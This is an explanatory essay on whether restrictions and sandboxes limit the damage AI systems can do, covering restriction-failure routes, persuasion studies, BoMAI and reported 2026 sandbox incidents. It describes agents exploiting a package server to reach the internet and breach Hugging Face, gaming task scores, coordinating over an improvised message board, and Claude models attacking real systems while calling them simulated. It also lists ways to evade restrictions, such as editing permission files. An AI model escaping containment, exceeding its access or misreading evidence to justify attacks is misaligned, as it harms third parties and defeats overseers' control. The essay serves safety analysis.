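*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) sets out an argument that restricting a general system's task and tools would not limit the damage it can do. The argument concerns the claim that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. People could avoid this by specifying goals perfectly or by restricting what the agent can do. The argument holds that perfect specification is unrealistic and that restrictions will fail by default against a sufficiently powerful agent. The paper presents this as a representative argument and takes no position on whether its conclusion is true.

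They list four ways for restrictions to fail, and the email assistant could in principle use all of them:

- It could act through people and institutions. An assistant that can't send messages might persuade the owner to send them.
- It could act through tools, copies or successors. It might leave a script in a shared folder, where another program with wider permissions later runs it.
- It could disable the restriction itself. If its permissions are in a settings file that it can edit, it might edit the file.
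- It could do something that nobody foresaw. An assistant with access to the owner's calendar might write to strangers by inviting them to meetings, because calendar programs email the invitations automatically.

The last three are a problem for the calculation of $B(T)$, which assumes that $T$ is fixed. Kovarik and colleagues argue that we can't use a model to test whether a powerful agent would escape its restrictions unless the model includes those restrictions as part of the environment, where the agent might change them. The bound that matters is $B(T^*)$, where $T^*$ contains $T$ and every further tool the system could gain by using the tools it has. For Shannon's chess machine, $T^*$ is the same as $T$, because no series of chess moves gives it a new kind of output. For an assistant with a command line and some stored passwords, $T^*$ might include nearly everything on the network.

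This is a good reason to keep the settings file somewhere the assistant can't write to, but a weaker reason to give up on restrictions, because the argument assumes an agent capable of arbitrarily powerful optimisation and leaves open how capable a real system would have to be. The routes also depend on which outputs people leave available. Forty chess moves, each chosen from about 30, can carry at most about 200 bits of information, or roughly 25 typed characters. A system would struggle to manipulate a government with so little information, and somebody would have to be trying to decode the moves to receive any of it.

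Damage that a system causes by influencing people is harder to prevent, because nearly every useful assistant produces text that somebody reads. Researchers can at least measure how much text alone influences people.

### Persuasion by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the policies, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

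The debaters moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a later experiment, professional canvassers moved people 6.9 points, which was 5.9 points less than the AI systems did. Among participants who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader, depending on the group of persuaders.

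In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and Claude by 21.3 pence.

So a system that can only output text can influence people more than skilled humans can, at least in conversations like these. This supports the first route on the list. It also matters for the email assistant that can only read and draft, because the owner's judgement is the main safeguard there. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy, since whether they thought their persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

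But the experiments fall far short of showing that an agent can steer people precisely. The participants were paid volunteers who talked to strangers about public policy and could give away at most £1. Nobody tried to get them to reveal a password or break a rule at work. The effects also faded. Five to ten months after the conversations, the AI systems' effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuasive system still has to reach its targets, which logins and identity checks often make harder.

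One result suggests that limiting the length and speed of a system's replies would help. The AI systems normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made an AI system write about as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it lost its entire 4.1-point lead over debaters who had practised against AI. It made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. A cap on length and speed is easy to enforce and doesn't require anyone to judge what the text means. But the capped system would still be about as persuasive as an expert debater, and if it held a million conversations at once, it would reach far more people than any debater could.

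### Services that stop when the job is done

Eric Drexler doubts that people need a single, open-ended agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that a large collection of AI services could provide everything people want from general intelligence, including the development of new services. Each service would deliver a bounded result, using bounded resources in a bounded time. To plan a bridge, a firm might use one service to propose designs, another to test them in simulation and a third to estimate the cost. Each would stop when its job was done, and people would decide what to build.

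Limits on time and resources are useful because they work even when nobody has predicted what will go wrong. Knight Capital lost about $115 on each of its 4 million unwanted trades. If its router had stopped after 10,000 trades and waited for a person to approve more, the loss would have been about $1.15 million instead of over $460 million. Such a limit helps much less when a single action can be disastrous, as with the 737 MAX. A 10,000-trade limit would also have stopped Knight's router constantly on ordinary busy days, so somebody would probably have raised the limit.

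The services also have to stay separate. If the design service can call the purchasing service, and the purchasing service can call the bank, then the firm has a system that can do everything they can do. The limit on the damage the services can do together depends on these connections, so each one needs as much care as the email assistant's permissions.

The Bounded AI proposal keeps the agent but tries to limit its abilities as well as its access. Mateusz wants systems that can have large effects inside a chosen domain and very little effect outside it, and that people can interrupt before any harm becomes uncontrollable. A laboratory assistant, for instance, would understand chemistry and design experiments, but it would not be good at modelling human psychology or at the computer engineering needed to copy itself elsewhere. An outside reviewer would check each experiment for safety before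 it was run.

If this worked, it would address some of the failures that Kovarik and colleagues list. A system that understands little about people is unlikely to persuade them to let it through, even if it can write to them. But this is a limit on competence, so it doesn't lower $B$.

The proposal looks most convincing when the useful abilities are very different from the dangerous ones. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, has helped biologists a great deal and has no obvious way to take over anything. Mateusz's computer assistant is a harder case because it should be good enough with computers to tidy folders and fix small operating system faults, but not good enough to get around its own safety measures. Those abilities overlap heavily, and Mateusz accepts that many valuable domains have this problem, including medical research and software for life-critical systems.

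Mateusz argues that a system can have one ability without another, noting that in early 2025 OpenAI's o1 could answer doctoral-level science questions but couldn't play noughts and crosses perfectly. Nobody had chosen that weakness. To build a bounded system, developers would have to choose its weaknesses in advance and make them last.

A commenter on the proposal doubted that a system could yet reason excellently in one narrow domain without reasoning well about everything else. The commenter also argued that bounded systems wouldn't stop other developers from building unbounded ones. Mateusz replied that people's view of the risks and benefits depends partly on what kind of AI is available, so a useful bounded system might weaken the case for racing towards an unbounded one, though this would not be easy.

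In 2012 Holden Karnofsky proposed an older version of this idea, a "tool" AI that recommends actions and leaves people to carry them out, as a map program suggests a route. Gwern Branwen objected in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which can act for themselves will be more useful and will also learn better, because they can choose their own experiments. Mateusz summarises the result as a problem of incentives, because the people who control a restricted system would often get more out of it by relaxing the restriction.

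### How much access people give

The available data fit that objection. Stein collected 177,436 publicly available tools for AI agents, created between November 2024 and February 2026, and sorted them into tools for reading data, tools for analysing it, and action tools, which change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% over those 16 months. Most of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or a web browser, which do the most to undermine a short list of tools. Downloads don't prove use, and the data exclude private tools, but the change is large enough that it probably reflects a real trend.

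Most of the action tools were for jobs with moderate stakes, such as editing files, though tools for financial transactions were growing quickly. Agents also increasingly help to make the tools, with the share of new tool packages showing signs of AI assistance rising from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. People still mostly direct that work, but the supply of new permissions no longer depends on how fast people can write code.

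Owners can keep a powerful tool and still require a person to approve each use. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, so some of them had apparently switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That can work for a mistake in a program, which the user can undo, but not for an email that has already gone to a customer.

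Irreversible actions seem uncommon so far. In Anthropic's sample of actions by agents built on its models, 0.8% appeared irreversible and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. These figures are rough because a Claude model made the judgements. Even a small risk per action can add up over a long task. If each action independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action.

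Pressure to widen access also comes from outside the companies that sell AI. On 5 December 2024, somebody published an unofficial tool that connected AI agents to Google Calendar. Anthropic added its own version to Claude four months later, and OpenAI added one to ChatGPT four months after that. If a developer withholds a tool for safety, its customers may have already connected one themselves.

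## Can a sandbox restore the limit on damage?

An owner who can't anticipate every program an assistant might write can still choose where those programs run. In a sandbox, the assistant can keep its command line and even delete every file it finds without damaging anything outside it, because the files are copies and the network has no route to real systems.

A sandbox limits the system's environment. It doesn't change the system's understanding or objective, so a model that can break into computers keeps that skill, and a wrong objective stays wrong. But if the separation is complete, the most the system can do is ruin the copies inside the sandbox, whatever its objective. The chess engine had the same kind of limit without anyone having to maintain it, because it could only output chess moves. People have to build a sandbox, connect it to whatever the work requires, and keep repairing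 it.

### The channel that has to stay open

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) described an early version of this problem, which was how to run a program so that it "cannot transmit information to any other program except its caller". Suppose a firm runs another company's tax software on its accounts and doesn't want that company to see the figures. Blocking the network may not be enough, because the software could leave the figures in a file that its maker can read later, or signal them to another program by slowing the computer down in a pattern.

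Lampson makes an exception for the caller because the caller wants the answer. This exception is harmless with tax software, since the secrets belong to the caller anyway. But an AI system whose objective may be wrong can affect the outside world through a caller who acts on its answer. A program is therefore never wholly isolated if people use its output.

Suppose that nothing can leave the sandbox except a message $m$ from some set $M$, and let $o(m)$ be the worst outcome that could follow once people receive it. If damage to the copies doesn't matter, the harm bound becomes

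$$B_{\text{sandbox}} = \max_{m \in M} H(o(m)).$$

An engineer might ask a sealed system whether a bridge design is safe and allow it to answer only yes or no. $M$ then has two members, but a wrong "yes" could still kill everyone on the bridge. Shortening the message doesn't make the harm small, but it lets the engineer think through both possible answers and arrange a second check before construction starts. If the answer is a 300-page design, nobody can think through every design the system might send, and a long text can also persuade its reader to skip the check.

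### Results that nobody has to keep

Testing avoids much of this difficulty. A developer who wants to know whether a model can break into a computer needs only a score, and can delete everything else the model produced. The score still affects decisions, such as whether to release the model, but the developer can repeat the test if the score looks wrong.

An agent's work has to leave the sandbox to be useful. A firm that asks an agent for a payroll program, for example, wants to use it to process real wages. Once the firm installs the program, the program can affect whatever the firm's computer can affect, and the sandbox in which the agent wrote it no longer limits the damage it can do.

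Good behaviour during tests is also weak evidence of good behaviour afterwards. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

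Even a test usually needs something from outside the sandbox. An agent that writes software needs packages, the ready-made components that most programs rely on, so its sandbox often connects to a server that supplies them.

### A locked room and a short-sighted agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, proposed Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), an agent whose isolation also removes its reason to affect the outside world. It is probably the best formal attempt at such a design.

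BoMAI runs on a computer with no network connection, in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and every step left in it scores zero. In episode $i$, which has $m$ steps, the agent tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=0}^{m-1} r_{(i,j)}\right],$$

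where $r_{(i,j)}$ is the reward at step $j$. Later episodes don't count.

BoMAI can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave the room until all of the episode's rewards are final. If the operator wants a plan for cancer research, the agent gains by producing one that impresses the operator during the episode. Persuading the operator to leave and build it a bigger computer would gain it nothing, because any benefit would come after the rewards are final. An agent that maximises reward over its whole lifetime would have a reason to take control of whatever supplies its rewards, and to stop people from taking it back.

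The agent still has to learn how its world works, and it could learn something false. For example, it might conclude that its reward is the number stored in a particular memory cell of the computer rather than the number the operator types, since both theories could fit every reward it has received. It might then try to trick the operator into starting something outside the sandbox that later changes the cell.

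Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the agent prefer theories that need little memory. A theory that uses $\ell$ memory cells to predict what happens during an episode starts with a weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. Calculations about the time between episodes are not penalized. A theory in which outside events affect the current rewards has to keep track of those events during the episode, which should take extra memory. If it takes ten extra cells, the theory starts with about a thousandth of the weight of an otherwise similar rival when $\beta$ is 0.5, and one ten-billionth when $\beta$ is 0.1. This ratio stays the same as long as the two theories predict equally well.

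The paper proves that BoMAI's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds that of a human mentor, to within any margin. The mentor chooses the actions in some episodes, less and less often as the agent runs out of things to learn. The paper also proves a safety result about "benign" theories, in which an episode's rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode caused. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the probability that the agent eventually plans only with benign theories approaches one.

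Several assumptions carry the proof:

- The true description of the world is among the theories that the agent considers. This requires such an enormous collection of theories that no real computer could run BoMAI.
- The room leaks nothing, and nobody has tampered with the computer.
- Any sufficiently accurate theory that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one.

The memory assumption seems the most doubtful. A theory might describe the room slightly crudely and use the memory this frees to model the outside world. The assumption is that this stops working once a theory is accurate enough, but Cohen and colleagues don't derive it from anything more basic. Their evidence is that, among the better game-playing agents on a public leaderboard, those in larger environments used more memory, but this is only loosely related to what the proof requires.

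Strengthening the memory penalty improves the safety guarantee, but it also weakens the guarantee about how much help the agent will need from its mentor. The proof's upper limit on that help is inversely proportional to the starting weight of the true theory. If the true theory uses 100 cells, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the limit by a factor of around $10^{69}$, and a theory of a room with a person in it would need far more than 100 cells. The agent might never need that much help, but a limit that high is useless as a guarantee.

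Both theorems describe what happens eventually, so they don't rule out an ambitious agent in the early episodes. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent will learn quite soon that opening the door ends its rewards, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Their argument sounds reasonable for an agent that starts out knowing nothing, but it is harder to apply to a language model already trained on much of the internet.

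BoMAI also has an incentive to be convincing, which isn't always the same as being correct. Cohen and colleagues accept that it may deceive the operator but don't consider this dangerous, because people can discover the mistake and try again, for example by asking in the next episode for the best argument against its last proposal. The researchers take blackmail more seriously, since the agent could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward. But it can carry out a threat only through the operator, who can prevent this by doing nothing after leaving the room.

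So the design removes a motive for harm, but the agent can still cause it. A convincing but mistaken cancer treatment could still kill patients, and $B_{\text{sandbox}}$ includes that outcome. The design also removes the motive only while the room is sealed. If something outside can raise the agent's score before the episode ends, the agent has a reason to try to use it.

### Barriers that failed at OpenAI

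OpenAI's agents were in that position in July 2026. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, each agent ran in its own container, without direct access to the internet. A server inside the company's research network supplied software packages. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do.

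Agents got past these barriers by using previously unknown flaws in the package server. They reached the internet on 8 July and then the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By 13 July they had run their own code on 41 of its production machines, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. One agent copied part of a private dataset into a public one. Agents also gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI says the incident didn't affect its products or customer data.

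The agents were trying to improve their scores. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks online. Three AI safety researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). According to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026), the agents found a way to cheat on any ExploitGym task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. On either account, the outside world could help an agent's score during its run, which BoMAI's locked door is designed to prevent.

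Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of them (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised on the package server.

Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the improvised channel. They all had legitimate access to the same server, so they could start leaving each other messages without breaking anything. The shared server joined their sandboxes into a single large sandbox, where each agent's discoveries were available to all the others.

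Agents had already reached the internet through the same server in May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the server. It took the server offline, fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents found another way out the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

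The independent investigation doesn't establish how well OpenAI handled those warnings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The investigation's web version gives a longer period, starting on 26 June, but that also excludes May.

A developer can't throw away all the results of a sandboxed training run. It deletes the files but keeps the model, and whatever the model learned leaves the sandbox with it. OpenAI found that some models had earned rewards in training before July by probing systems they weren't supposed to touch, and that this probing increased during one of the training runs behind the main model in the attack. That model had also trained during the period when agents could use the message board and reach the internet.

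### Barriers that were never there

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a piece of secret text. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did, after a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the exercises.

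Anthropic searched 141,006 runs and found three incidents. It later discovered that the search had missed some runs, which included a fourth incident.

| Model | What it reached | Harm | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Systems belonging to third parties | Break-ins | Attacked after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company with the same name as the fictional one | Took credentials and user data, and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
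| Claude Mythos 5 | Fifteen real systems and a security company's database | Harmful software ran on the systems, and the model used stolen credentials | Kept describing the internet as a simulation |
| Internal research model | One company's application and unrelated accounts | Break-ins | Stopped when it realised the target was real |

The agents at OpenAI defeated the barrier meant to contain them. Anthropic and its partner both thought a barrier was in place, but nobody had set one up. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a third case, in which AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test and the model took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet.

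Someone can find an open connection in a few minutes by trying to use it before a test begins, but no equivalent check can show that a working barrier has no undiscovered flaws. Anthropic believes its own incidents wouldn't have happened if the exercises had been isolated as intended. This is probably right about those runs, but it isn't much reassurance about the models. In later tests with tasks that a model could complete only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, Mythos 5 was the most willing of the models tested to do so.

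Telling a model that it is in a sandbox can also make a leak more dangerous, because the model may treat real targets as part of the simulation. Anthropic relied heavily on this explanation in its first account and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It has since retracted much of that account. Its researchers restarted the Mythos 5 run from various points with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model mostly continued its attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and was reckless about the possible harm.

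In a simulated version of the same exercise, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Models that still do so 30% of the time would be a poor second line of defence if a barrier failed. Before taking such actions, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so nobody knows how well these figures predict behaviour on real systems.

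Both companies took a long time to notice the failure. OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July, twelve days after they reached the internet and four days after Hugging Face had announced the break-in. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest of the first three incidents went undetected for roughly three months. The office added that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught them. The fourth incident dates from January, so it went unnoticed for more than six months.

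### What the developers changed

OpenAI cut its research sandboxes off from the package server and at first blocked all their outbound connections. It also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. In the longer term, it plans to run risky work inside virtual machines (software imitations of separate computers) with two independent layers of network control, so an agent would have to defeat both to get out.

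A second layer helps less if both layers can fail together. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail one time in a million. If there is also a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a single mistake opens both, the combined risk is about a hundred times higher. At OpenAI, a shared server supplied hundreds of agents and also gave them a way out, so the plan's attention to shared services may matter more than the number of layers.

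Both companies now rely more on monitoring. OpenAI is extending software that reads models' reasoning and actions, and staff must pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the monitor's developers have already studied the July logs, so those logs are an easy test. OpenAI's staff also received real alerts in June and let the test continue.

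Anthropic built a classifier that blocks an action when a model appears to be trying to escape or unexpectedly has internet access. It found that its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in these incidents. But another monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated led the monitor to treat the attack as simulated too.

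Outside testers who use Anthropic's unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards must follow new rules. The sandbox should connect only to the model unless the test needs more, and someone must verify this before each evaluation. Testers should ask the model to try to escape, ideally inside a second sandbox. They should also tell it "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the first still applies if the sandbox turns out to have internet access.

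Testers must also confirm that the task can be solved inside the sandbox. Like BoMAI's door, this rule weakens the motive to leave, because a model that can finish its task inside has less reason to search outside. Anthropic has some evidence that the motive also depends on training. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that models had exploited or could exploit, and that model broke out of a simulated sandbox and attacked simulated companies. None of the publicly available Anthropic models tested in the same simulations misbehaved as badly.

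### How often does a sandbox hold?

Nobody appears to have published the share of sandboxed runs that stayed contained. The closest available figures are from Anthropic. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, used a Claude model to review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found nothing else as severe. The four incidents involved seven runs.

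Dividing the seven runs by the 481 million transcripts wouldn't give a failure rate, because most of the transcripts weren't from hacking exercises, many came from models with no reason to leave, and the search was for serious incidents, not for every escape. The seven runs also had no barrier to defeat, so they can't show how well a barrier works. Anthropic separately reviewed recent tests it had run with its own sandbox tools and found no case of a model breaking through to outside systems it wasn't supposed to reach. It did find models using configuration mistakes, though without compromising anything outside. It didn't say how many runs it had reviewed.

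Even a very low escape rate could be too high. If a sandbox contains 99.99% of runs and a developer does 100,000 runs, about ten will escape. This assumes that the runs are unrelated, but at OpenAI, an agent that found a way past the barrier could pass it on to the others.

### What a sealed sandbox can guarantee

The limit on damage from a sandboxed agent has to account for everything the agent could reach through any of the sandbox's connections, so one unsafe connection is enough to raise the limit, however safe the others are. A sandbox with no connections would limit damage almost as firmly as the chess engine's domain did, and developers can get fairly close to that when they need only a score from a test.

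The sandbox limits the damage from the payroll program only until the firm installs the program. While the agent is writing the code and testing it on invented employees, the worst it can do is waste the firm's time. Once the program starts paying real wages, it could empty the firm's bank account, even if the agent never escaped the sandbox. The firm can have a programmer read the code before installing it, or ask the bank to refuse any payment above last month's total. The bank's refusal would still work if the programmer missed something.
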